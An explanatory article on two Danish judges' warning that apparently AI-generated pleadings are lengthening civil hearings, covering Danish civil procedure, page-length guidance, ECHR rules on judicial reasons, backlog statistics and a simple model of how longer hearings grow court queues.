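# The Danish judges' warning that AI-written pleadings lengthen court hearings

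## What did the Danish judges warn about?

In November 2026 two Danish judges warned that lawyers' written submissions in civil cases had become far longer, probably because of artificial intelligence (AI), and that this was lengthening court hearings. Jacob Waage, who heads the district court in Frederiksberg, spoke to Djøfbladet, the magazine of a Danish union for lawyers, economists and other social scientists. Johann Herzog, a high court judge and board member of the Danish Association of Judges, spoke to the news agency Ritzau. Realtid's *120 sidor om en trasig bil* ("120 pages about a broken car"), an article on a Swedish business news site, reported both judges' remarks.

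The judges warned that a court can now receive a document of up to 120 pages in a small dispute over a defective car, and that a hearing which used to take one day can now take one and a half. Both are examples from a judge's work. Neither judge gave a count of pages or hearing days across cases, and neither can prove that AI is causing the increase.

### The documents and the hearing

Most cases in the ordinary Danish courts begin in a district court (*byret*). A party who loses there can generally appeal to one of the two high courts (*landsret*), and in special cases the dispute can go on to the Supreme Court (*Højesteret*). The warning concerned civil cases, in which one party sues another, such as when a buyer sues a car dealer to get his money back.

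Before a civil trial, each side sends the court written pleadings (*processkrifter*) that set out its claims, its account of the facts and its arguments. Shortly before the trial, each side also files a statement of claims (*påstandsdokument*), which lists what it asks for and its main arguments. At the main hearing (*hovedforhandling*), which is the oral trial, the parties present the case, witnesses give evidence and the lawyers argue.

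Waage's example was a statement of claims, which a lawyer writes after setting out the case in earlier pleadings at whatever length they saw fit. The statement only has to bring together the points that matter for the hearing, so a very long one is odder than a very long earlier pleading.

### 120 pages about a car

Waage said three or four pages should be enough for a pleading in a minor dispute, such as one over a defective car. Such pleadings can now run to 120 pages, with long summaries of judgments, references to the Court of Justice of the European Union and passages on human rights.

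The court president was well placed to observe the length of statements of claim, and his figure of "up to" 120 pages is the top of a range. The three or four pages is his opinion of what such a case needs, and he did not present it as the length that lawyers used to file. The two figures therefore don't show that statements of claim have grown thirtyfold or fortyfold, because that would compare the worst recent case with an ideal. Neither figure shows the typical length, now or five years ago.

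Some of the material Waage listed can be relevant in a car case. Danish consumer sales law partly implements an EU directive, so an EU court judgment on who has to prove a defect may well help a buyer. Human rights are harder to connect to such a case. Waage complained about superfluous material and did not suggest that the case summaries were false.

Accurate but irrelevant summaries of judgments are harder to dismiss than fabricated citations, the better-known problem with AI in court, which refer to judgments that do not exist. A judge who looks up a fabricated citation finds nothing and can disregard it. With an accurate summary of a real judgment, someone has to read it and think about the case before concluding that it adds nothing. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a Washington state judge who met the same difficulty. She had to explain to a party that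 a document, which she believed came from a chatbot, described the law correctly but had no bearing on the dispute.

### One day becomes one and a half

Herzog made the broader claim that courts all over Denmark see the same development. No single judge can observe that directly, so his claim presumably rests on what colleagues tell him, and as a member of the association's board he hears more from them than most judges do. The association also looks after judges' interests, including their workload. That is no reason to disbelieve him, but he is reporting an impression shared by the people who do the extra reading. Other evidence would be needed to show how similar the growth is in Copenhagen and in a small court in Jutland, or in car disputes and building disputes.

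He said hearings grow longer because a court must generally examine every legal question the parties raise. More questions mean longer preparation, and a main hearing that once took a day may now need a day and a half.

Herzog was illustrating what may happen to a hearing, and he did not say how many hearings it happens to. Realtid's description of its own article turns this one example into a figure of 50%. The arithmetic is correct, but neither judge uses the percentage in the article, and it is not the average growth of Danish hearings. If all hearings were planned for one day and one in ten took half a day longer, the average would rise by 5%.

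Herzog's example of the day and a half does not establish how much processing time, the time from the filing of a case to its decision, has grown. Civil cases that went to a main hearing in the district courts took a little over 23 months on average in the first half of 2025, according to the Danish Court Administration, and nearly all of that is preparation and waiting. Djøfbladet presented lawyers' urge to write (*skrivelyst*) as lengthening the wait at the courts. Herzog drew the same connection when he told Ritzau that courts were spending time they could have used on other cases, which he called counterproductive when cases already take so long. The connection is reasonable as an argument about where judges' time goes.

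Realtid calls Herzog a high court judge in one place and a district judge in another. The first is almost certainly right, because the December 2024 seniority list from Danmarks Domstole, the Danish court service, lists him as a high court judge since 2023. High court judges mostly hear appeals, so together the two judges can speak about both levels at which parties normally argue a civil case. The list also includes a Jacob Nygaard Waage, who is probably the Frederiksberg president. If so, Waage had led his court for less than two years when he spoke, and his sense of what lawyers used to file may also come partly from appeals.

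### Why the judges suspect AI

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It builds an answer by adding each predicted piece and then predicting the next. A lawyer can give the chatbot the contract, the correspondence and the other side's pleading, and ask for every argument that might help. At 350 words a page, 120 pages come to 42,000 words, which a chatbot writing 50 words a second would produce in 14 minutes.

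Each extra page takes a lawyer working without AI more time, at the lawyer's or the client's expense, and this used to discourage length without any court rule. Arbel (2025), in the law review article *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, argues that AI tools sharply reduce the cost of producing legal material, for both lawyers and people without a lawyer. He welcomes the prospect of more people pursuing their rights, but warns that courts may do their own work less well as a result. The Washington courtroom shows the imbalance that worries him. The judge there used to get one or two motions (formal requests to the court) from a person without a lawyer. She told Law360 that such a person can now file ten in twenty minutes.

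Danish public offices had seen something similar before the judges spoke. A municipal adviser in Silkeborg, a town in Jutland, estimated that citizens used AI to help write about one in five of the complaints he received, according to a report by the broadcaster DR relayed in DK Havenergi's *Artificial intelligence burdens municipalities with incorrectly filled complaints* (2026). Many were very long and full of errors. When one citizen sends in 40 or 50 of them, a specialist needs a day or two to deal with them. The complaints come mostly from people with no legal training, so they are weak evidence about what law firms do, but they do show Danes using AI to write at length to public authorities.

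This explains how AI could have produced the long pleadings, but Herzog said only that he suspected it had. He found AI a natural explanation because law firms are investing heavily in AI tools. The investment shows that many lawyers have these tools, but not whether they used them for the longest documents or whether those documents would otherwise have been short.

Waage has seen filings in which the sender forgot to delete the chatbot's reply. One still contained the opening of the answer. It repeated the user's question about whether a person who had lost 200,000 kroner at a casino could demand the money back, then offered things to say in court. In such filings, nobody has to infer AI use from the length or style.

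Waage said such slips are most common among people who conduct a case without a lawyer, though he has seen them from lawyers too. The casino reply reads as advice to someone about to appear in court in person, which fits the first group better. Waage did not connect it with the 120-page statement of claims or any other unusually long document. The forgotten replies show that some people send chatbot text to Danish courts and, by Waage's account, that some lawyers do. They don't show what share of the long pleadings were written with chatbots, because careful users delete such replies before filing.

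At least one Danish lawyer has publicly admitted a problem with the same type of document. According to B.T.'s *Profileret advokat erkender AI-fejl i dokument sendt til Højesteret* (2026), the defence lawyer Erbil Kaya acknowledged AI errors in a statement of claims he had sent to the Supreme Court in 2025 and said he would tighten his procedures. His case was criminal, and the problem was errors rather than length.

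### What the judges fear

Herzog's other concern was for clients. When a lawyer includes every available argument, the most important ones can get lost among the less important. He said AI is good at writing long and persuasive text, so the lawyer has to remove whatever does not matter to the case. This is a professional judgement, and he did not point to a case that a party had lost for this reason. But a judge knows which arguments affected the decision, while the lawyer often has to guess.

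If Herzog is right, a lawyer who files 120 pages harms his own side, so judges and lawyers are less at odds over the warning than they first appear. Some lawyers agree with the complaint. Heute's *Falsche Beweise! KI sorgt für Chaos vor Gericht* reports that Brett Dixon, president of the Law Society, the solicitors' body in England and Wales, told the Guardian that a commercial AI produces 60 rambling pages where a lawyer using human judgement would write three. Dixon's figures, like Waage's, are a vivid illustration from someone who knows the work and are not based on a survey.

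The judges' remarks mostly leave out lawyers' incentive to include weak arguments. Clients rarely complain about a useless argument, but a lawyer who omits one that might have won can expect an angry client. When each argument took hours to write, lawyers left out many weak ones to save time. With a chatbot, leaving an argument out takes more effort than including it, because the lawyer must read the draft, decide what is weak and be ready to defend the cut. Herzog's advice asks lawyers to do this work, which the chatbot has not made easier.

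Waage said it is "an enormous social problem" if courts spend time on superfluous things. Whether the problem is that large depends on how much time courts spend this way, which he did not estimate.

Herzog also said that he could be worried about how things will look in two years if the development continues. This is the only forecast in either judge's remarks, and he gave no number or date by which the courts would be in difficulty. It assumes that lawyers will keep filing more text as the tools improve. They might instead learn to ask for shorter drafts, or clients might refuse to pay for a hearing that runs into a second day.

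According to Herzog, judges have already discussed whether to take inspiration from the Supreme Court, whose guidance recommends at most 10 to 20 pages. The district courts and high courts have no equivalent. This is milder than the possible page cap that Realtid used to introduce this part of the story. A recommendation does not in itself let a court send back the 120 pages about the car.

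## What are written pleadings for, and how long should they be?

Written pleadings in a Danish civil case prepare for an oral hearing. They show the other side what it has to answer and the judge what the two sides disagree about. The constitution of 1849 promised public and oral proceedings throughout the courts, but most Danish courts kept conducting cases in writing until the Administration of Justice Act (*retsplejeloven*) took effect in 1919. In *Højesteret og retsplejen*, Dahl and Christensen describe oral proceedings as the decisive new feature of that reform for the district courts and high courts. The Supreme Court had heard cases orally since its foundation in 1661.

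### The car case, from writ to judgment

Suppose a buyer paid 250,000 kroner for a used car, the gearbox failed after two months, and the dealer refuses to take the car back. Danmarks Domstole's *Vejledning om behandling af civile sager ved byretterne* (2025), a guide to civil cases, describes the steps a district court would follow. A group of judges first drew up the guide, and the courts last revised it in August 2025. It is not a statute, and a court can choose another procedure in a particular case.

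The buyer's lawyer must explore a settlement before suing, and a party who skips this may have to pay the resulting costs. The lawyer then opens the case by filing a writ (*stævning*) on the courts' web portal. The writ must contain a complete account of the facts, and the lawyer uploads the contract, the emails and the repair estimates with it. The dealer's lawyer normally has four weeks to file a defence (*svarskrift*), which must state exactly which parts of the buyer's account the dealer disputes. If the dealer files no defence, the judge will normally find for the buyer without a hearing.

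Both sides should try to cover the case so fully in these two documents that the judge can schedule the main hearing at once. If something is missing, the buyer can file a reply and the dealer a rejoinder, and further pleadings can follow. The judge sets the deadlines, and if a party misses one, the judge may exclude the new material or treat the party as absent. The guide doesn't limit the number or length of pleadings.

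A preparatory meeting, usually by telephone, takes place two to eight weeks after the defence. This is when the judge has the most influence over the shape of the case. The Danish textbook *Procesdokumenter og digital retssagsbehandling i civile sager* explains that the parties control the substance of the dispute and the court directs the procedure. The judge therefore asks about settlement, what each witness is supposed to prove and how many hours the hearing will take. The judge can suggest a written statement in place of a witness, and can refuse an expert inspection that nobody requested in time. The textbook includes no power to make a lawyer drop a legal argument.

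In a dispute over a broken gearbox, the expert inspection (*syn og skøn*) may well matter more than any pleading. An independent expert examines the car and answers written questions from both sides. The parties may ask any question within the subject the court has approved, unless it is obviously superfluous. Even here, judges rarely intervene, and they usually wait until the main hearing to decide how much weight to give the questions and answers.

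The preparation normally ends eight weeks before the main hearing. Two weeks before the hearing, each lawyer files the statement of claims. Section 357 of the Act requires it to contain the claims, the grounds (*anbringender*) for them, and lists of the documents the party will rely on and the evidence it will present. Lawyers must word the grounds so that the judge can use them in the judgment, and the judge may simply reproduce the statement there. Unless the judge takes the time to condense it, a very long statement can therefore produce a very long judgment.

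If a lawyer files the statement late or leaves out what section 357 requires, the court may treat the client as absent, and the client can lose the case as a result. The guide describes no such risk for including too much.

If several judges or expert judges sit, the buyer's lawyer also compiles a bundle (*ekstrakt*) of the pleadings and the documents that the parties will use in court, and the dealer's lawyer approves it. The judges normally prepare from the bundle rather than from everything on the portal. An ordinary car case has one judge, and the lawyer compiles a bundle only if the judge orders one. Statutes and earlier judgments belong in a separate collection of legal sources, where the lawyers should mark the relevant passages in the margin. With that collection, the judge has little use for long case summaries in the statement of claims.

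At the main hearing, the buyer's lawyer presents the case. Both lawyers' closing arguments should concentrate on what is disputed and doubtful and largely match the statements of claims. Danmarks Domstole also advise that briefly reviewing many judgments rarely affects the outcome. This advice concerns oral argument, but it applies equally to the written summaries of judgments that Waage complains about. After the hearing, a single judge normally gives judgment within four weeks. The judge may first indicate how the case will end, so that the parties can settle on those terms.

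### Small claims follow a simpler procedure

If the buyer wanted only 40,000 kroner for a new gearbox, the case would normally follow the simplified procedure (*forenklet proces*) instead. This is the usual procedure for cases worth up to 100,000 kroner, about €13,400, and in it the court does much of the lawyers' preparatory work. The judge guides the parties, decides after the writ and the defence whether more pleadings are needed, and drafts the questions for an expert after discussing them with both sides.

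Once the court has enough information, it normally also writes the final summary of the dispute, which lists both sides' claims, views and evidence. The parties have 14 days to comment. The list binds them, and their closing arguments must start from it. The buyer's lawyer does not open the hearing by presenting the case, and judgment normally follows within two weeks. Parties are expected to be able to prepare without lawyers in most cases, so a winner can recover only limited legal costs.

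This makes Waage's example a little puzzling. A minor dispute over a defective car sounds like a case for the simplified procedure, where the court's own list serves as the statement of claims. A lawyer can still file a long writ or defence, though.

The most likely explanation is that the car was worth more than 100,000 kroner. Many cars are, and a buyer who wants to return one usually claims the full price. The parties can also agree to use the ordinary procedure, or the court can move a small case there because the facts or law are complicated. Pages on EU law and human rights could help a lawyer argue for this, but a judge who found them irrelevant would have no reason to agree.

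So the courts can already handle small disputes without relying on lawyers' restraint. But this does not help when a buyer wants 250,000 kroner back, even though that case may be as simple as a claim for a new gearbox.

### What each level of court asks for

The high courts' own guide, Vestre og Østre Landsret's *Vejledning om behandling af civile sager ved landsretterne* (2019), covers appeals and the few cases that begin in a high court. The Supreme Court's current guidance to advocates is Højesteret (2025). An earlier version, Højesteret (2023), helps explain the page figure in the news reports.

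| Court and year of guidance | Statement of claims | Summary pleading | Recommended length |
|---|---|---|---|
| District courts, 2025 | Claims, grounds, documents and evidence, normally due two weeks before the hearing | Sometimes useful, mainly in complicated cases | No page figure |
| High courts, 2019 | The same contents, with the grounds set out systematically and briefly, normally due one week before the hearing | Sometimes useful, mainly in complicated cases that begin there | No page figure |
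| Supreme Court, 2023 | Necessary only if the party files no summary pleading | The normal document, focused on the main issues | 10–15 pages as a starting point |
| Supreme Court, 2025 | The summary pleading takes its place | Claims, background, overview of the grounds, facts and full argument | At most 15–20 pages in the great majority of cases |

Realtid reported that the Supreme Court recommends at most 10 to 20 pages. The current wording is "højst 15-20 sider" (at most 15 to 20 pages), in at least 12-point type, which the court considers possible in the great majority of cases. Realtid probably combined this range with the 10 to 15 pages in the 2023 version, a small error that hides the court's five-page increase. The court did not explain the increase, though it remarked in the 2025 guidance that the written material in its cases takes up far more space than it used to.

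As reported, the lower courts do not recommend a number of pages, either in the district courts' guide or in the high courts' chapter on statements of claims and summary pleadings. The high courts do ask for grounds that are "systematisk og kortfattet" (systematic and brief). The district courts' guide, revised in 2025, does not ask even this of the statement of claims.

The Supreme Court's figure also applies to a different document from the one Waage described. A summary pleading contains the party's full argument, not only its main points. The closest thing to a statement of claims in the Supreme Court is the pleading's overview of grounds, which comes near the start and should take up no more than one or two pages. The Supreme Court expects to base its account of the party's case on that overview. If one or two pages can hold the grounds in a case of general legal importance, Waage's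 three or four pages for a minor dispute are not unreasonably strict.

The comparison has a limit, because a case reaches the Supreme Court with at least one judgment that already records the facts and the testimony. A district court starts without one, so a lawyer there may need more room to explain what happened to the gearbox. That could justify a few more pages of facts, but not long summaries of judgments.

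### Why the Supreme Court wants short pleadings

In the 2023 version of its guidance, the Supreme Court said that its page figure was not an absolute limit and that it accepted longer pleadings in large cases with complicated facts. The 2025 version drops that sentence, but it still leaves room for exceptions because its figure is meant to fit "the great majority of cases", and it sets no penalty for exceeding that figure.

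The Supreme Court was apparently stricter about the format of bundles than about the length of pleadings. Under the 2023 rules, it could return a bundle that contained plastic covers or metal clips, and it could dismiss an appeal if the bundle was late or incorrectly prepared.

The Danish Supreme Court (Højesteret) wants brevity because of how its judges work. It tells lawyers to assume that the judges read the summary pleadings thoroughly before the hearing. The judges at the hearing normally do not read the other pleadings. In its 2023 guidance, the court explained that its judges usually begin deliberating on the day of the hearing or the day after, so they need to know the arguments in some detail beforehand.

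The summary pleading covers every issue, and the lawyer uses the hearing to concentrate on the decisive ones, usually for no more than an hour to an hour and a half. The Supreme Court still considers everything in the summary pleading unless the lawyer expressly withdraws it. This means a lawyer can safely leave minor points out of the speech, but also that any weak arguments in the document remain part of the case.

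For the same reason, the Supreme Court warns lawyers not to write the pleading as a script for their speech. It asks them to avoid repetition, refer to sources instead of quoting them, and explain what each source means for the case. Its advice on human rights law is especially relevant to Waage's example. Lawyers should describe the case law of the European Court of Human Rights in general terms and cite the latest or leading judgment, rather than go through a long series of judgments.

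Judges elsewhere want shorter documents too. The International Association of Judges sent its member associations a questionnaire about limiting procedural documents and received almost 40 replies. Van Osch (2025) reports in *Procedural documents, when do they turn from a help to a hindrance* that the questionnaire had no question about whether documents were too long, but most of the replies assumed they were. This is good evidence of what judges think, though a lawyer might object that it leaves out the views of the people who write the documents.

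Danish lawyers also have a legal reason to include too much. According to an official answer to Folketinget, the Danish parliament, a party needs the appeal court's permission to raise new claims and grounds if the other side objects. A careful lawyer will therefore include even doubtful grounds in the district court. This can explain a long list of grounds, but not long quotations, because one clear sentence is enough to raise a ground.

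### Must a court examine every question?

Herzog's premise that they generally must is broadly true of the preparation and the hearing, but much less true of the judgment.

Under section 338 of the Administration of Justice Act, a court in a civil case cannot award a party more than the party has claimed, and it can consider only the grounds that the party has raised, apart from the few that a party cannot waive. If a car buyer never argues that the dealer lied about the mileage, the judge cannot normally decide the case on that basis. Each additional ground is another possible basis for a decision, which the judge has to understand before knowing whether it will matter.

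The section covers only grounds, though, not everything a lawyer writes to support them. "The gearbox was already defective at delivery" is a ground. Ten judgments about defective gearboxes are support for it, and the judge may decide that two are enough. Judges also know the general rules of sales law, and Danmarks Domstole tell lawyers that they need not prove well-known legal principles at the hearing. A 120-page document may contain only five grounds, in which case Herzog's rule requires the court to consider only five questions.

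The judge has some ways to find those five. Section 339 of the Act allows a court to question a party whose account is unclear or incomplete, so a judge can ask the lawyer which grounds the client really relies on. Section 341 allows a court to refuse evidence it considers irrelevant, such as a witness who knows nothing about the car. It does not give the court the same power over irrelevant legal arguments, which the judge can reject only after considering them.

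The number of grounds a judgment must deal with depends on who wins. Suppose the buyer's lawyer raises twelve independent grounds for returning the car. If the judge accepts one that justifies the whole claim, the other eleven no longer matter. But to find for the dealer, the judge has to reject all twelve. Extra grounds therefore create the most work when the party raising them loses, and a lawyer with a weak case has the most reason to add them.

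The same applies in reverse to the dealer's defences. The dealer may argue that the gearbox was sound at delivery, that the buyer ruined it and that the complaint came too late. A judge who finds for the buyer must answer all three arguments, but one who finds that the complaint came too late can dismiss the claim without deciding what happened to the gearbox.

### What must the judgment answer?

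Section 218 of the Act requires judgments to contain reasons. Danish courts must also follow the European Convention on Human Rights, whose Article 6 guarantees a fair trial. The European Court of Human Rights, which rules on alleged breaches of the convention, has decided several cases about how complete a court's reasons must be.

In *Van de Hurk v. the Netherlands* (1994), a Dutch dairy farmer complained that a tribunal had not dealt with all his arguments about his milk quota. The Strasbourg court rejected this part of his complaint, holding that Article 6 requires a court to give reasons but not to answer every argument in detail. It also held that a domestic court must properly examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence, including arguments it need not answer in detail, although it decides what is relevant.

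*Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994) shows when a court's failure to answer an argument breaches Article 6. A landlord wanted to evict the tenant of a bar for installing gaming machines without permission. The tenant argued, among other things, that the landlord had sued too late. He won at first, but lost on appeal in a judgment that did not mention the time limit. The Strasbourg court found a breach because the argument could have decided the case and therefore needed a specific answer. Without one, nobody could tell whether the Spanish court had rejected the argument or overlooked it.

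Under the Spanish case, a judge with a 120-page document about a car must answer any point in it that could change the result. If the dealer's lawyer mentions on page 87 that the buyer complained too late, the judge cannot find for the buyer without dealing with that point. The answer may be a single sentence, such as that the buyer wrote to the dealer within a week of the breakdown. A general passage about human rights that could not change the result needs no separate reply. The length of the document doesn't change which points the judge must answer, but it makes them harder to find.

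Judges therefore have good reason to read the whole document, even though they can ignore much of it when they write. In Austria, where a claimant in Salzburg had filed 400 pages, the president of the judges' association said in Kurier's *KI und die Justiz* that judges still have to read it all. The same practical problem arises in Denmark, because a judge cannot know that a page is superfluous before looking at it.

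No Danish rule requires judges to give every page equal attention, and *Kraska v. Switzerland* (1993) suggests that Article 6 does not either. A Swiss federal judge had said during deliberations that he had not had time to study the whole file. The Strasbourg court found no breach because there was no evidence that the judges had failed to examine the appeal with proper care.

A district court judge who receives the 120-page statement of claims has to look through all of it once and read closely what the party asks for, the grounds, the disputed facts and the list of evidence. If Waage is right that three or four pages are enough for such a case, the part that needs close reading may be about that long. The judge can skim the summaries of judgments and return to those relevant to a ground that could decide the case. In the judgment, the judge must answer the losing side's potentially decisive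 points, which may take a page or two in a dispute over a gearbox.

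## How could longer pleadings lengthen hearings and queues?

Børsen's *Dommere advarer* (2026), which carried the Ritzau story about the judges' warning on 12 November, described courts already under strain, with cases waiting for a decision. Most of that backlog built up before anyone blamed AI.

### How long was the queue?

Ordinary civil cases with a main hearing in the Danish district courts took an average of 23.1 months in the first half of 2025, according to the Danish Court Administration's tables (Domstolsstyrelsen, *Detaljeret sagsstatistik for civile sager ved byretterne*, 2025). The average ranged from 14.7 months on the island of Bornholm to 31.1 months in Frederiksberg, where Waage is president and the wait was the longest of the 24 district courts. But the average case that ended in Frederiksberg that spring had begun in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so chatbots did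 not create the queue it joined.

Civil cases that went to a main hearing took an average of 20.6 months nationally in 2021, according to Okholm, Rothe and colleagues (2022) in *Domstole i knæ* ("Courts on their knees"). The average was 22.9 months in 2024, according to Domstolsstyrelsen's *Gennemsnitlig sagsbehandlingstid for afsluttede hovedforhandlede civile sager opdelt på udvalgte sagstyper*. The average for all ordinary civil cases is lower because many end without a hearing. It was 13.7 months in 2024, according to *Nøgletal*, Domstolsstyrelsen's regular set of key figures. It was 14.9 months in the first quarter of 2025 (*Nøgletal*, 2025) and 14.5 months for January to September (a later *Nøgletal*, 2025).

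The average case time can rise without the queue growing. The Court Administration counts a case's time only when the case closes, so a court that clears a batch of four-year-old disputes raises its average. Something like this probably happened in 2025. The district courts closed 30,703 civil cases of all kinds in the first half of the year and received 30,074, and by September the number of pending civil cases had fallen 6.2%.

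The averages for single courts also fluctuate. In Kolding the wait fell from 27.5 months in 2024 to 18.9 in the first half of 2025, when the court gave only 63 judgments after a hearing in ordinary civil cases. With so few cases, a handful of old ones can move the average by months. An extra month's wait caused by longer pleadings in one court would be very hard to detect in these statistics.

An appeal adds a second wait. For January to August 2025, Vestre Landsret (2025), the high court for western Denmark, reported an average of 19.9 months for civil appeals about financial matters. A dispute that took the average time at both levels would last more than three and a half years.

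All these figures are at least a year older than the judges' warning. They describe the queue before the long documents arrived, so they cannot show whether the documents have since made it worse.

### What did people blame before AI?

The Bar Council (*Advokatrådet*), which leads the Danish Bar and Law Society, commissioned *Domstole i knæ* from the consultancy Copenhagen Economics to estimate the cost of shorter waits. Okholm and colleagues estimated that meeting the council's targets, which were generally 40 to 50% below 2021 waits, would require 1.4 billion kroner in extra funding up to 2030, with 64 more judges. They forecast that without more money, an ordinary civil case with a main hearing would take 50.1 months in 2030.

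The 1.4 billion is the estimated cost of meeting targets that lawyers chose, assuming that the number of new civil cases stays at its 2019 level. If that number kept falling, about 600 million would be enough. The international comparison is harder to dispute. Denmark spent less per inhabitant on its courts than any other EU country, and only Ireland had fewer judges per inhabitant.

Demanding criminal cases were also becoming more common, and politicians gave them priority. Okholm and colleagues assumed that this would continue. In their forecast, criminal cases therefore take no longer in 2030 than in 2021, while civil cases take 143% longer because they get only the judge time that is left over. Danske Advokater, the trade association of Danish law firms, argued in a 2020 note to the Danish parliament that more money for police and prosecutors and fixed deadlines for certain criminal cases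 would inevitably put more pressure on the courts. The figures for 2024 fit this account, with pending criminal cases falling by 26.3% and pending civil cases rising by 1.0%.

So far the forecast has been too pessimistic. If the average had risen evenly towards 50.1 months, it would have reached about 30 months in 2024, but the actual figure was 22.9. However, the forecast assumed no new money, and the courts have since received some. Domstolsstyrelsen's *Årsberetning 2024* (2025) covers the courts' work on a multi-year funding agreement, and a 2024 draft bill, *Lov om ændring af retsplejeloven, lov om skifte af dødsboer og arveloven*, proposed more judges.

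But courts cannot take on judges quickly, because a candidate must first serve nine months as a temporary judge in a high court, and the high courts have limited room for them. Money can also run out at short notice. In January 2023 Copenhagen City Court, the country's largest, warned of even longer waits after a budget deficit contributed to a hiring freeze, Ekstra Bladet reported.

Scheduling was another possible cause of delay. Danske Advokater (2023) told parliament's legal affairs committee that the problem was the courts' scheduling times, meaning how far ahead a court has to look for a free day, rather than lawyers' diaries. An association of law firms can be expected to take that view. But the Bar's ethical rules forbid lawyers to take on a case if they know their diary will seriously delay the hearing, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

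Retsplejerådet, a council that advises the Danish Ministry of Justice on court procedure, reviewed the causes of slow civil cases and possible remedies in its *Katalog med anbefalinger til nedbringelse af sagsbehandlingstiden i civile sager ved domstolene* (2023), and included long pleadings among the causes. The council thought the rules were broadly good enough but that courts and parties were not making the best use of them. It warned that very large civil cases can "svulme op" (swell up) during preparation, so that without firm control the parties exchange too many pleadings and make each one needlessly long. It wrote this in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, when few Danish lawyers can have been using ChatGPT for pleadings.

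The most recent list of causes and remedies comes from the Danish Bar and Law Society (Advokatsamfundet). In June 2026, a seven-member working group published the society's *Anbefalinger om effektivisering af større civile retssager* (2026), which recommends ways to make larger civil cases more efficient. The group wrote that some of these cases have gone on for very many years without a judgment, partly because criminal cases take priority but also for many other reasons. It thought preparation alone should take no more than two years, even in a larger case, but said it takes longer in very many cases.

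None of the group's six main recommendations is about AI, although it met the high court presidents and the chair of the judges' association while preparing them. The group wants the parties to put their claims, grounds and evidence in the first pleading as far as possible, and to add more later only with the other side's agreement or for a special reason. It would normally replace the joint expert inspection with statements from each side's own expert, and most oral testimony with written witness statements. It also wants judges to manage cases more actively, and both sides to give short opening statements in place of the long opening presentation. The last recommendation is to draw up guidelines for larger cases.

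These proposals would shorten hearings partly by moving work onto paper. A judge who no longer hears the long presentation has to learn the case from the documents beforehand, which takes longer if the documents are bloated. A lawyer who has only one good chance to raise a ground has more reason to include doubtful ones. The proposals could still save time overall, but they depend more than the present system does on lawyers writing concisely.

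### From pages to hours

The most obvious effect is that judges spend more time reading. At 250 words a minute, the 42,000 words in a 120-page document take nearly three hours, while four pages take less than six minutes. A judge who skims the case summaries will need much less time. Three judges normally hear an appeal in a high court, and each has to read the document.

The timing of a long pleading also matters. A court can allow for a long writ or defence when it books the hearing, but the statement of claims normally arrives only two weeks beforehand. If a 120-page statement raises more points than the court can hear on the booked day, the judge must hurry the lawyers or find more time in a full calendar. The continuation may be weeks away, and by then the judge will have to reread part of the file.

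The other side also has to respond. If the buyer's lawyer adds ten pages on a new ground, the dealer's lawyer must read them and will want to answer anything the judge might accept. The buyer may then want another round of pleadings. If each side gets four weeks, as the dealer does for the defence, one extra round adds about eight weeks to the preparation.

An extra round of pleadings often does not delay the case, because the hearing is months away and the lawyers can write while they wait. But if the judge cannot book the hearing until the lawyers have finished writing, the eight weeks add to the time spent in the queue.

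The number of disputed points affects a hearing's length much more than the number of pages does, because nobody reads 80 pages of case summaries aloud. If the buyer's lawyer adds eight grounds and both lawyers spend ten minutes on each, that adds 160 minutes, which would account for most of the extra half day in Herzog's example. A new ground may also require another witness.

After the hearing, the judge has to write a judgment that answers every point that could have changed the result. Ten more points may take a few more hours. The judge cannot hear other cases during those hours, so the people in those cases wait longer too. According to Slovenske novice's *Alarm na slovenskih sodiščih!* (2026), Damjan Orož, president of Slovenia's Supreme Court, warned that long, badly written filings affect every party's right to a trial within a reasonable time.

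### How much could the queue grow?

Suppose a court receives 100 new cases a year, each needing one hearing day, and has 100 hearing days, which is just enough to keep up.

If a share *s* of the cases now needs a day and a half, the average hearing takes 1 + 0.5*s* days. If *s* is 20%, the average is 1.1 days, and the year's 100 cases need 110 days. The court still has only 100 days, so it hears about 91 cases and leaves nine for the next year. Those nine take about a tenth of a year to hear at the new pace, so a person who files at the end of the year waits about 1.2 months longer than one who filed at the beginning.

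The wait grows by another 1.2 months the next year, because the court again receives more work than it can do. After five years the wait is six months longer, even though *s* has stayed at 20%.

More generally, for any share *s*, a year's cases bring 50*s* more days of work than the court can do. A court that sits 100 days a year needs *s*/2 years, or 6*s* months, to clear the excess from each year.

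| Share of hearings that take half a day longer (*s*) | Hearing days needed | Cases heard in 100 days | Added wait per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 105 | 95 | 0.6 months |
| 20% | 110 | 91 | 1.2 months |
| 50% | 125 | 80 | 3 months |
| 100% | 150 | 67 | 6 months |

A 50% increase in hearing time belongs in the bottom row, where every single hearing runs half a day over.

In the first half of 2025, Domstolsstyrelsen counted 1,339 ordinary civil cases that ended in a judgment after oral argument and 170 that the parties settled after the main hearing, 1,509 in all. If each hearing had been planned for one day and one in five had taken half a day longer, as in the 20% row, the district courts would have needed about 150 extra days in six months, or roughly one day a month for each court. Frederiksberg, with 102 such cases, would have needed about ten extra days over the half-year. A court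 could cope with that in a quiet period, but with a full calendar it would have to take the days from other cases.

### What would change the result?

Booking in whole days would make the result worse. A court that sets aside two days for a day and a half of hearing may be unable to fill the last afternoon. If it always loses that half day, the cases that run over take up two days each. At *s* = 20% the court then needs 120 days and hears about 83 cases, and the wait grows by 2.4 months a year.

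Spare days can absorb the extra hearing time. The invented court has none, so even a small *s* makes its queue grow. With 110 hearing days instead of 100, it could handle *s* = 20% without a growing queue. Real courts have some slack because some hearings are cancelled. In its 2023 proposals, Danske Advokater suggested that courts with many judges and courtrooms should overbook, since there are almost always cancellations. But a court that already does this has used up its slack, and a hearing that overruns may then collide with the next one. The Court Administration has no figures on how many civil hearings the courts postpone, or why, so nobody knows how much spare time there is nationally.

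Settlements also free up hearing days. Only about 30% of the ordinary civil cases that the district courts closed in the first half of 2025 had a main hearing. The rest ended in other ways, for example because the parties settled earlier, one side withdrew or the defendant never answered. Long pleadings in those cases took time to read but didn't use up a hearing day. Among the cases that reach a hearing, nine more settlements in every hundred would cancel out *s* = 20% in the example.

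It is hard to predict whether long pleadings make settlement more or less likely. A car dealer who receives 120 pages may decide that fighting on costs more than the car is worth. But the confident arguments in the document may also lead the buyer to overestimate the case and refuse a fair offer. If the parties settle the evening before the hearing, it is too late for the court to give the day to another case.

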